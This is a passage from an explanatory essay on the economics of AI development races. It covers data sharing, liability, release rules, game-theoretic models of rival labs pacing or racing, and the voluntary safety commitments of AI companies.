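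Chatbot conversations would be much harder to anonymise than search queries. Thousands of people type "cheap flights Lisbon", but a long conversation about someone's divorce may identify them even with names removed. A regulator that removed everything long or unusual would have little left to share.

Stricter privacy rules can also help the leader. If people can easily keep their data private, every company learns more slowly. An incumbent that has already learned all it needs loses nothing, but Hagiu and Wright point out that slower learning hurts the companies that still have the most to learn.

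### Letting people take their data with them

Data portability avoids part of the privacy problem because each person decides whether to move their own data. It mainly reduces the switching costs that come from within-user learning. If a long-standing user can move an assistant's memory to a rival that makes fewer mistakes, they can switch without losing the benefit of that memory.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to data portability since 2018, but only for data they have provided. Regulators interpret this to include records of what people did on a service, but not what the company inferred from those records. People can therefore take their chat histories with them, but may not be able to take the assistant's conclusions about how they like things explained unless they ask it for a written copy.

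Data portability does little to reduce the leader's advantage from across-user learning. If 1 percent of users move, their new provider gets 1 percent of the leader's conversations, and the leader usually keeps what it learned from them. Portability can also help the leader, because it makes switching to the most popular assistant easier.

### Open models and public computing power

Governments can also help followers directly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) encourages open-weight models and calls for easier access to computing power for start-ups and academic researchers. Newcomers can build on open models, so launching early gives a developer less time alone in the market. Gan's model implies that policy should go further and have labs publish their capability findings at once, but governments have mostly supported open models and access to computing power.

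The main objection to open models is misuse. A company can stop serving someone who asks its chatbot for help with a cyberattack, but not someone who runs the model on their own computer. That person can also train the model further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open models, but it was written about much weaker models than today's.

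Open models can also make a race worse by making rivals' systems more alike. In the earlier example, the early entrant kept 75 percent of the market. If both companies now built on the same open model and their risks became identical, that share would have to fall to about 68 percent to bring the value of a head start back to where it was. Choi and colleagues therefore want policymakers to limit this similarity as well as first-mover advantages, but they admit there may be few ways to do either. A government that supported several open models built in different ways would limit similarity better than one that backed a single national model.

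Public computing power is less risky when researchers use it to study safety. If it goes to new companies that want to build the most capable models, it may add competitors to the race.

### How much should a developer pay for harm?

Liability works on the cost of a bad launch instead of the reward for a quick one. Choi and colleagues derive the amount that would make a developer without rivals choose the launch date that is best for society. As before, a safe system earns the developer 1, λ is the chance that the system is unsafe, and *L* is the liability. Users gain *C* on top of the developer's profit, and an unsafe system does total harm *D*. One period on the market is then worth:

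- to the developer: (1 − λ) − λ*L*
- to society: (1 − λ)(1 + *C*) − λ*D*

Dividing the second line by 1 + *C* gives (1 − λ) − λ*D*/(1 + *C*). This is the same as the first line if

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*)

At this level of liability, every option is worth exactly 1 + *C* times as much to society as to the developer, so the developer's best option is also society's. This holds for the choice between launching at once and testing first, because both options consist of the same gains and losses.

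If *D* is 10 and *C* is 1, *L* is 5. The developer should pay for only half of the harm because it receives only half of the benefit of a safe system. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious. Suppose a test would catch 90 percent of unsafe systems and the two periods count equally. Society then gains from skipping the test only if the chance of danger is below about 18 percent.

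| Liability | The developer skips the test if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 10% |

A court using this formula would need to know how much users gain, which is hard to measure when many of them use the product for free. The formula also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. Suppose the liability is 5, and the developer thinks its system has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe while the regulator thinks the chance is 20 percent. The developer expects to gain 0.70 in the first period, so it launches. The regulator expects society to lose 0.40. Choi and colleagues cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who find that taxing developers for external harm doesn't produce the best outcome when regulators can't see what developers believe. They propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

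### Why the right liability doesn't stop a race

Now suppose that two companies each face the liability of 5. Each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, a test would catch every unsafe system, and the correlation between the risks is 0.5. The first company to launch keeps 90 percent of the market. Each company's profits over the two periods are:

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
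| Company waits | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Company launches | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Launching is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both launch and earn 0.34 instead of 0.44. Society is 0.40 worse off than if both had waited.

The liability makes each company take proper account of the public, but a company can still gain by launching early to take customers from its rival. In this example, a liability of about 6.9 would be enough to make both wait. But the right figure depends on the size of the lead and how similar the companies' systems are, and a court would have trouble estimating either. The same liability would make a company without close rivals too cautious. Choi and colleagues therefore use liability to bring the companies' joint interest into line with society's, and want other measures to deal with the race.

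### When the company can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose it owes 5 after a disaster but goes bankrupt after paying 2. With the same 20 percent chance of danger, it now expects to gain 0.80 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 from its first period on the market, so it launches without testing even if it has no rivals. Raising its liability to 50 doesn't change this decision, because the company would still pay only 2.

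Liability restrains Google more than it restrains a start-up with a few months' money in the bank, because the start-up has less to lose. If the two are rivals, the start-up can be more reckless, and Google may have to hurry to keep up. A law could narrow the gap by making developers buy insurance before they launch. Insurers would then have a reason to ask about testing and charge careless companies more. But insurers would also run out of money in the very largest disasters.

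Liability works best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as bad medical advice, because victims can sue and developers can learn what carelessness costs. Even then, the penalty may come late. For example, Character.AI's app had been on the market for two years before Garcia sued.

### Who has to obey a release rule?

A release rule stops companies from launching before they finish testing. If it bound both companies in the table, each would earn 0.44 instead of 0.34, so they might welcome it. If it bound only one, that company would earn 0.15 and its rival 0.53. A moderate rule that covers every competitor may do more for safety than a strict one that covers half of them. The regulator wouldn't need to know how large the lead was, but would still have to judge which systems are dangerous enough to hold back.

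Choi and colleagues give the EU's AI Act as an example of direct regulation that may be justified when liability isn't enough. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it's based, so it covers most of the main rivals. But developers mostly assess their own models and, unlike drug companies, don't need a regulator's approval before launch, so a developer under pressure can still rush the assessment.

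The Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. These were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. As first adopted, the Act largely exempts systems that are on the market before the rules take effect, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. If that exemption is kept, a postponement would give companies more time to launch systems before the rules apply, and another reason to do so.

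The United States has a formally voluntary framework, which *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls a licensing system in practice. The article reports that an executive order in June asked companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release and said that this was not a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

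The government has shown that it can delay a launch. But companies can't easily predict when it will, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company that fears losing customers to a rival needs to know that the government would delay the rival too, and it can only guess at that unless published rules replace case-by-case decisions.

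In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law he wants Congress to pass. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is unusual because it applies to a lab's internal use of a model. Unlike an ordinary release rule, it would therefore slow the intelligence feedback loop and leave time for testing. But a fixed wait wouldn't remove the reason to race, because the lab that finished its model first would also finish waiting first. To change that, the wait would have to depend on how well the model does in its safety tests, so that a lab could save time by being careful.

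David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that established companies favour rules that newcomers can't afford. If the required testing cost $20 million, that would be 20 cents per user for a company with 100 million users and $20 per user for one with a million. A law could avoid much of this disadvantage to newcomers by exempting models below a certain level of capability from the tests.

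An American law would bind all American labs equally, unlike the voluntary framework or one company's promise. It would do little to constrain a Chinese lab that trains its models in China and lets anyone download them. The best of those models are some months behind, so American labs could probably wait 60 to 90 days once and still be ahead. But they would have to wait again for each much stronger model, and the delays would add up unless China adopted a similar rule.

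## When is it rational for rival developers to hold back together?

Labs could also wait without a law if they trusted each other to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both sides say they want it.

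### How much trust does waiting require?

Askell and colleagues describe the choice as a game between two developers. Each can cooperate, by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, or defect. One developer's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Developer defects | *c* | *d* |

If the developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it is rational to cooperate when

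*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The probability *p* measures how much a company trusts its rival to cooperate. In the launch example from the model by Choi and colleagues, each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and cooperating means testing before launch. When the early entrant keeps 75 percent of the market, a company's payoff is 0.287 if both wait (*a*), 0.205 if only it waits (*b*), 0.268 if only its rival waits (*c*) and 0.237 if neither waits (*d*). A company that gives its rival a 50 percent chance of waiting expects 0.246 from waiting and 0.253 from launching, so it launches. At 80 percent, it expects 0.271 from waiting and 0.262 from launching, so it waits. The two choices are equally good at about 63 percent.

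When the early entrant keeps 90 percent, *b* falls to 0.156 and *c* rises to 0.317. Launching then pays more even if the rival is certain to wait, so no amount of trust is enough. The same calculation for other market shares gives:

| Share that the early entrant keeps | Trust needed for waiting to be rational |
|---|---|
| 90% | No level is enough |
| 80% | 96% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 65% | None |

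When the early entrant's share is between about 65 and 81 percent, each percentage point off that share lowers the required trust by about 6.5 points. A smaller lead helps because a company gains less by launching alone and loses less by waiting alone.

This gives data-sharing rules a use they don't have on their own. In the earlier example, sharing all user data cut the early entrant's share from 90 to 80 percent, and both companies could still end up launching. At 80 percent, an agreement to hold back is possible, but only if each company is almost sure the other will keep to it. If easier switching for business customers cut the share by another five points, to 75 percent, each company would need to be only 63 percent sure.

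### Five factors and four strategies

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each developer is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher *p*).
- Shared upside: developers gain more when they all cooperate (a higher *a*).
- Low exposure: a developer loses less if it cooperates and its rival doesn't (a higher *b*).
- Low advantage: a developer gains less by defecting while its rival cooperates (a lower *c*).
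- Shared downside: developers do worse when they all defect (a lower *d*).

Small changes in the payoffs can greatly affect how much trust is required. In the example with a 75 percent share, improving any one of the four payoffs by 0.01 lowers the required trust from 63 percent to 53 or 54 percent. If one company visibly trusts the other more, the other also has more reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way.

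Askell and colleagues propose four strategies based on these factors. One is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as that developers can safely ignore security risks or that their interests conflict more than they really do. They also warn that hostile talk about an AI race can be self-fulfilling.

Developers can also do joint research on problems they all have, such as how to prove that a system will behave as intended or how to counter the misuse of fake images and video. This gives them safety methods they can all use, and each learns something about what the others are doing.

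They also want developers to open more of their work to scrutiny. A company could explain its release decisions, let outsiders visit its labs or pay people who find faults. Two rivals could do this in small steps, each waiting for the other before going further, so that neither risks much at once.

The remaining strategy is to reward high safety standards and penalise low ones. The reward could be praise, money or early access to the newest computing hardware, and the penalty could be a fine.

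Askell and colleagues think all four are unlikely to do much harm. That seems right for joint safety research, but less certain for accurate beliefs and openness. A company has more reason to launch if it learns that its lead would be larger, or that its system is safer, than it thought. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals cut their precautions when they discover that they are close to each other.

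Companies can agree on how carefully to test and still compete on price and features. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers, which is one reason antitrust law forbids agreements to end it. Joint safety work therefore cannot extend to prices or market shares.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The launch example is a prisoner's dilemma if the early entrant keeps 90 percent of the market and a stag hunt if it keeps 75 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. People who think a slowdown is hopeless often describe the race this way. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will go after the stag if confident enough that the other will too.

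Some writers argue that a race to build extremely powerful AI is a stag hunt, because nobody gains by winning a race that ends in catastrophe. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe costs *C*, and the first powerful system has a probability *q* of causing one. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A side that builds alone expects

(1 − *q*) − *qC*

This is negative if *q* is above 1/(1 + *C*). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, a side that expects its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. But if the rival is going to build anyway, the side may as well try to win, as in Tan's model.

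It is hard to know what value to give *C*. A company can't lose more money than it has, so a board that thinks only about shareholders might put *C* close to 1 and would build alone unless the danger was above 50 percent. A chief executive who expects to die in the catastrophe would choose a much higher value. One who hopes that AI will cure ageing might also value winning much more, which would make building more attractive.

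Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out a fuller version for two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Depending on the cost of a catastrophe, the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and how uncertain the technology is, they find four possible outcomes:

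- Both states pause.
- Both states race. This covers the prisoner's dilemma, along with some other games.
- Either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races.

The two states are most likely to both race when they are nearly level. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as a smaller early share does in the launch example. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. The case where only the leader pauses poses a problem for a voluntary agreement, because the leader's caution gives the laggard its chance to win.

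Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters by researchers and a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is fairly weak evidence about what states will do, because the public's fears affect the decision only if they change what leaders believe or what voters will tolerate. In a model of the international race by RAND, an American research organisation, a state likewise decides whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

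Both sides of this dispute are probably right about some races, since the launch example switches between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt when the early entrant's share falls by 15 points. The difference matters because believable promises can be enough for rivals to hold back in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, though, rivals can easily end up racing if they fear that the other side will.

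### When companies disagree about the danger

The table of required trust assumes that both companies put the chance of danger at 55 percent. If they disagree and the early entrant keeps 75 percent of the market, a company that puts the chance above about 58 percent waits whatever its rival does, and one that puts it below about 54 percent launches regardless. Between those two figures, a company's decision depends on how much it trusts its rival.

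If company A's estimate is 55 percent and company B's is 53, B will launch. A knows this and launches too, though it would have waited if B had shared its view. In the version with a liability of ten times a good period's profit, the range in which trust matters is even narrower, from about 9.9 to 10.6 percent with an early share of 60 percent.

Nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI system precisely, so two companies that both sincerely want to be careful could fail to cooperate because one is a little more optimistic. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A less cautious company sees less harm in defecting, so a cautious one expects to be left waiting alone. It might help if the companies agreed, before testing, on which results would delay a launch, since they could then act together without agreeing on the probability of harm.

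### The threat of losing future cooperation

Labs release new models several times a year, so a company that breaks an agreement may lose its rival's cooperation on every later launch. Suppose the companies face the choice in the launch example with each new model, and the early entrant keeps 90 percent of the market each time. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both companies wait until one of them launches early, and after that both always launch early.

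A company that keeps the agreement earns 0.287 per model. One that breaks it earns 0.317 once and 0.237 from then on. If each model matters *w* times as much to the company as the one before, keeping the agreement is better when

*w* > (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *d*) = 0.030/0.080 ≈ 0.38

So even in this prisoner's dilemma, the companies can cooperate if they care about the next launch at least 38 percent as much as the present one. If a company could break the agreement twice before its rival noticed, *w* would have to be about 0.6. Askell and colleagues say their one-shot game is probably too pessimistic, because reciprocity and retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

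A grim trigger is risky when companies can misread each other, because one honest mistake ends cooperation for good. An agreement that allows some forgiveness is more likely to last. Repetition helps only if there will be later rounds that matter. A catastrophe would end the game, as would a system so capable that its owner no longer fears competitors. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round.

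The calculation also assumes that no company starts a round ahead of the others. If the early entrant's lead carries over to the next model, a company gains more by breaking the agreement than these figures show.

### Pacing behind a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, replaces the separate rounds with a continuous race. At every moment, two companies choose how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

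Nobody is in danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which this happens, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up, because the existing system is still above the threshold.

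Each company's profit at a given moment is

exp(α*A* − β*B*)

where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The parameter α measures how much its own progress helps and β how much its rival's progress hurts. Since α is larger than β, both profit when they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level with each other go at full speed until they reach the threshold, then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one company is behind the other, it goes at full speed, while the leader chooses when to slow down and let it draw level.

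Take some invented values: α is 0.3, β is 0.2, *g* is 0.5, the companies discount future profits by 20 percent a year, and the hazard is 10 percent a year anywhere above the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster. If both pace, profits grow by 5 percent a year with no danger. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two options are worth:

- Racing: 1/(0.20 − 0.10 + 0.10) = 5
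- Pacing: 1/(0.20 − 0.05) = 6.7

Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth and 10 points of hazard, so it is a bad bargain for both. In general, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ*ₑ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The effective hazard, λ*ₑ*, is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same as the actual race, in which danger may grow along the way. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, shown here with the cutoffs for the example:

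| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting pacing is not |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)α | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, which is 15 percentage points a year in the example. If the hazard is higher than that, a leader at the threshold gains by staying there for a while, even though its rival catches up.

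The low region is the worrying one for everyone else, because these companies would not slow down even if the yearly risk of disaster were 4 percent. If they also discount the future heavily enough, no system of threats and promises between them can prevent a race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also considered the public's losses.

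In the middle region, a company should not pace unconditionally. If its rival raced forever, pacing would be worth only 2.9 in the example, while the rival would get 10. If each company had to commit to always racing or always pacing, the two would face a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can still be an equilibrium because if one company starts racing, its rival does too, and the first company gets 5 instead of 10.

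This makes one company's restraint a gamble. In a numerical case that Fudenberg and Koh give, a leader could slow down until its rival drew level. Against a rival that always raced, this was worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing on. (One lab's restraint also brought only part of the possible benefit in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.)

If companies start level with each other at the threshold and can see each other's progress, joint pacing is an equilibrium whenever it is worthwhile. Companies already far above the threshold may prefer to keep going. In the example, they will pause if safety needs less than about 2.3 years to catch up, and race if it needs longer. A late agreement may therefore fail even if the companies would have kept the same agreement earlier.

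Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the companies give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example fall to 2 and 6 percent, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium at a 10 percent hazard. More patient companies are also more willing to pace when danger grows during a race.

### When companies can't see each other's progress

Labs usually have better models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a lag *L*, when the company deploys the model. A company that has promised to pace can then race in secret for that long and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a lag of one year and *g* at 0.5, the lead equals six months of full-speed progress. The lead stays the same size after the rival finds out and starts racing too, and in this example it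 keeps the cheating company's profits about 11 percent higher than in an even race.

The longer the lag, the more tempting this is. For the invented values above, joint pacing can survive these lags:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Hidden progress is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting on AI models before release. Their analysis assumes that an AI model creates no danger until the company deploys it, so it omits another reason for early reporting, which is that models may be dangerous before then.

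Better monitoring doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again, and its rival finds out after a random delay. Each company also fears that the other is the type that will never stop. To end the race, one company can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date.

When companies can learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it is also more tempting to break an agreement to stop on a set date. Each company can keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

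Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the danger is extreme, with a hazard of 1 per year if their unit of time is a year. In one case, each company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. An agreed stopping date can still work if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, the companies always race. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a large improvement would support.

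Monitors also need something definite to check. Anyone can see when a company launches a product, but it is much harder to see how well the product was tested. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as breaking a promise to develop AI "responsibly", and that a company may break it without meaning to. Some governments have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason to reject strict rules on autonomous weapons.

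Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. If that is the reason, AI companies may need a government to enforce an agreement, even one they all want.

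### Would retaliation come too late?

The threat to race deters cheating only if a race would still hurt a company that has cheated. None of these models combines secret cheating with a data feedback loop, so what follows is an inference from them.

A data loop could make profits depend more on who is ahead. Suppose α rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and β from 0.2 to 0.5 in the pacing example. At a 10 percent hazard, the values of joint racing and joint pacing do not change, but the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained falls from 4.1 years to 1.3. Constant racing also remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 30 percent instead of 15.

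The loop could also make the lead grow after the rival has responded. With the original values, if the data a company gathers by cheating raise all its profits after discovery by another 20 percent, the longest lag falls to about 1.8 years. If the data raise those profits by a third, racing after discovery is worth as much as pacing, so the threat no longer deters cheating.

Secret training can feed the intelligence loop, but a secret model has no customers to supply data. The data loop starts only when the company releases something that its rival can see. To build up data unnoticed, a company has to hide its cheating inside a public product. It might skip half of the tests it promised and launch before its rival, saying that it had finished early, or let a "limited trial" grow to millions of users. Checking tests and trial sizes would therefore do more to protect an agreement from the data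 loop than checking what labs train in private.

The threat of retaliation also depends on how long the data stay valuable. If they go stale as quickly as Meta's did, a rival that responds a few months late can still catch up, so its threat remains mostly effective. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the rival might never catch up. OpenAI's experience after GPT-4 fits neither case perfectly, since it lost most of its lead in quality but kept its lead in users. If that pattern is typical, the customers a cheating company signs up are more likely to make retaliation come too late than what it learns from them.

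## What have AI companies agreed to, and does it change their incentives?

An agreement can slow a race only if it covers the companies that matter and they promise something that slows them down. Someone also has to check that they comply, and the penalty for a breach has to exceed the gain. The launch example gives a rough idea of how large that penalty must be. When the early entrant keeps 90 percent of the market, a company earns 0.287 if both companies wait and 0.317 if it launches alone. A penalty above 0.030 would therefore keep it from breaking an agreement that its rival keeps. If it expects the rival to launch, only a penalty above 0.081 would make it wait. If a safe system would earn $1 billion per period for a company with no competitors, these penalties are $30 million and $81 million.

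### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If rivals believed such a promise, it could make a race safer, because a company that expects to join the winner loses less by coming second. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. If the runner-up's promise cut enmity to 0.25, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.8 without being overtaken.

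But the promise covers only OpenAI, which also decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. No outsider checks that judgement, and the charter sets no penalty for getting it wrong. When several labs are about equally close to AGI, each can believe the others should help it. The promise also applies only to the last stage of AGI development, so it gives OpenAI no reason to hold back a chatbot before then.

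### Sharing warnings and publishing frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities.

A company often learns about such things by watching how people use its product. If one member finds that a certain wording gets its chatbot to help with a cyberattack, the others can test their own chatbots for the same weakness. Members then get some of the safety benefits of each other's users without sharing the data that make a product more attractive. This may also weaken one reason to launch early, since a company can learn about some faults from its rivals' experience. But the members agreed only to exchange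 information, so one could receive a warning and still launch its product the same day.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI all signed, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that defined how much risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

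That is a promise to give up a launch, which is rare in agreements among AI companies. However, each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The agreement gave nobody the power to decide whether it had broken them or to impose a fine.

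Lawyers call promises like these soft law, because they guide behaviour without being legally enforceable. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that if governments treat soft law as a permanent solution, they will get a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability.

California took a step towards enforcement with a law that took effect in January 2026. Large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. That is a thirtieth of the smaller penalty in the example above, though a company could commit several violations at once. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so it may be able to rewrite an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it.

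Breaking a voluntary promise can bring other legal trouble. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The law firm expects more congressional oversight in the coming year. If breaking a promise can lead to an investigation, companies have more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones.

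### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Several of the frameworks allow a developer to do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

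Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contains a more general reservation that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time had a comparable exception. If a reckless rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic might lower its safeguards because it would be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

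This reasoning is sound for one company considered alone, but every company can use it. If anyone can get instructions for a cyberattack from one chatbot, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to give them. Suppose, though, that one developer drops a safeguard, a second relaxes its own in response, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Each can truthfully say that it added little to the danger, even though their combined effect is large.

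In the launch example, a company with such a clause would wait if its rival waited and launch if its rival launched. If the early entrant keeps 75 percent of the market, a company already has a reason to do this without a framework, so the clause changes nothing. If the early entrant keeps 90 percent, a company that kept its word would pass up a profitable chance to launch alone. An agreement therefore needs the most outside support when launching early gives the largest lead.

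### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. The promise didn't depend on other companies pausing, though Anthropic later added an exception for cases where rivals were reckless. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a weaker one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

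Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Its practical reasons were that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had shown little interest in regulation, and a single company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place on its own.

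The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside reviews in some cases, and says it will match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it thinks that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

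The models partly support Anthropic's argument that restraint by one lab would help nobody. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. This result assumes that the cautious lab's rivals react only moderately, and Kaplan may have expected them to continue regardless.

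Anthropic's condition about being the leader also makes some sense, since a leader can slow down without falling behind. But it is hard to tell who is leading when labs keep their best models private. Two labs that are nearly level could each think the other is ahead, and then neither would slow down, even if both had made Anthropic's promise.

Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation group METR, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic needed to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He worried that if no clear line required the company to stop, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A fixed threshold, even an imprecise one, makes this less likely because outsiders can notice when a company moves it.

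### The campaign for pacing

If pausing alone would hurt a company too much, the alternative is for companies to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

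The requested tools are meant to check how AI chips are being used. A government can count the chips in a data centre, but it is harder to tell whether they are answering customers' questions, running safety tests or training a more capable model. Without a way to tell these apart, a company or country that slowed down would have to trust its rivals' word.

The letter doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Its signatories work for the labs but can't make commitments on the labs' behalf. But it is some evidence that many of the people building these systems would accept a slower pace if others did the same. That may matter to managers who fear their best researchers would leave a lab that slowed down.

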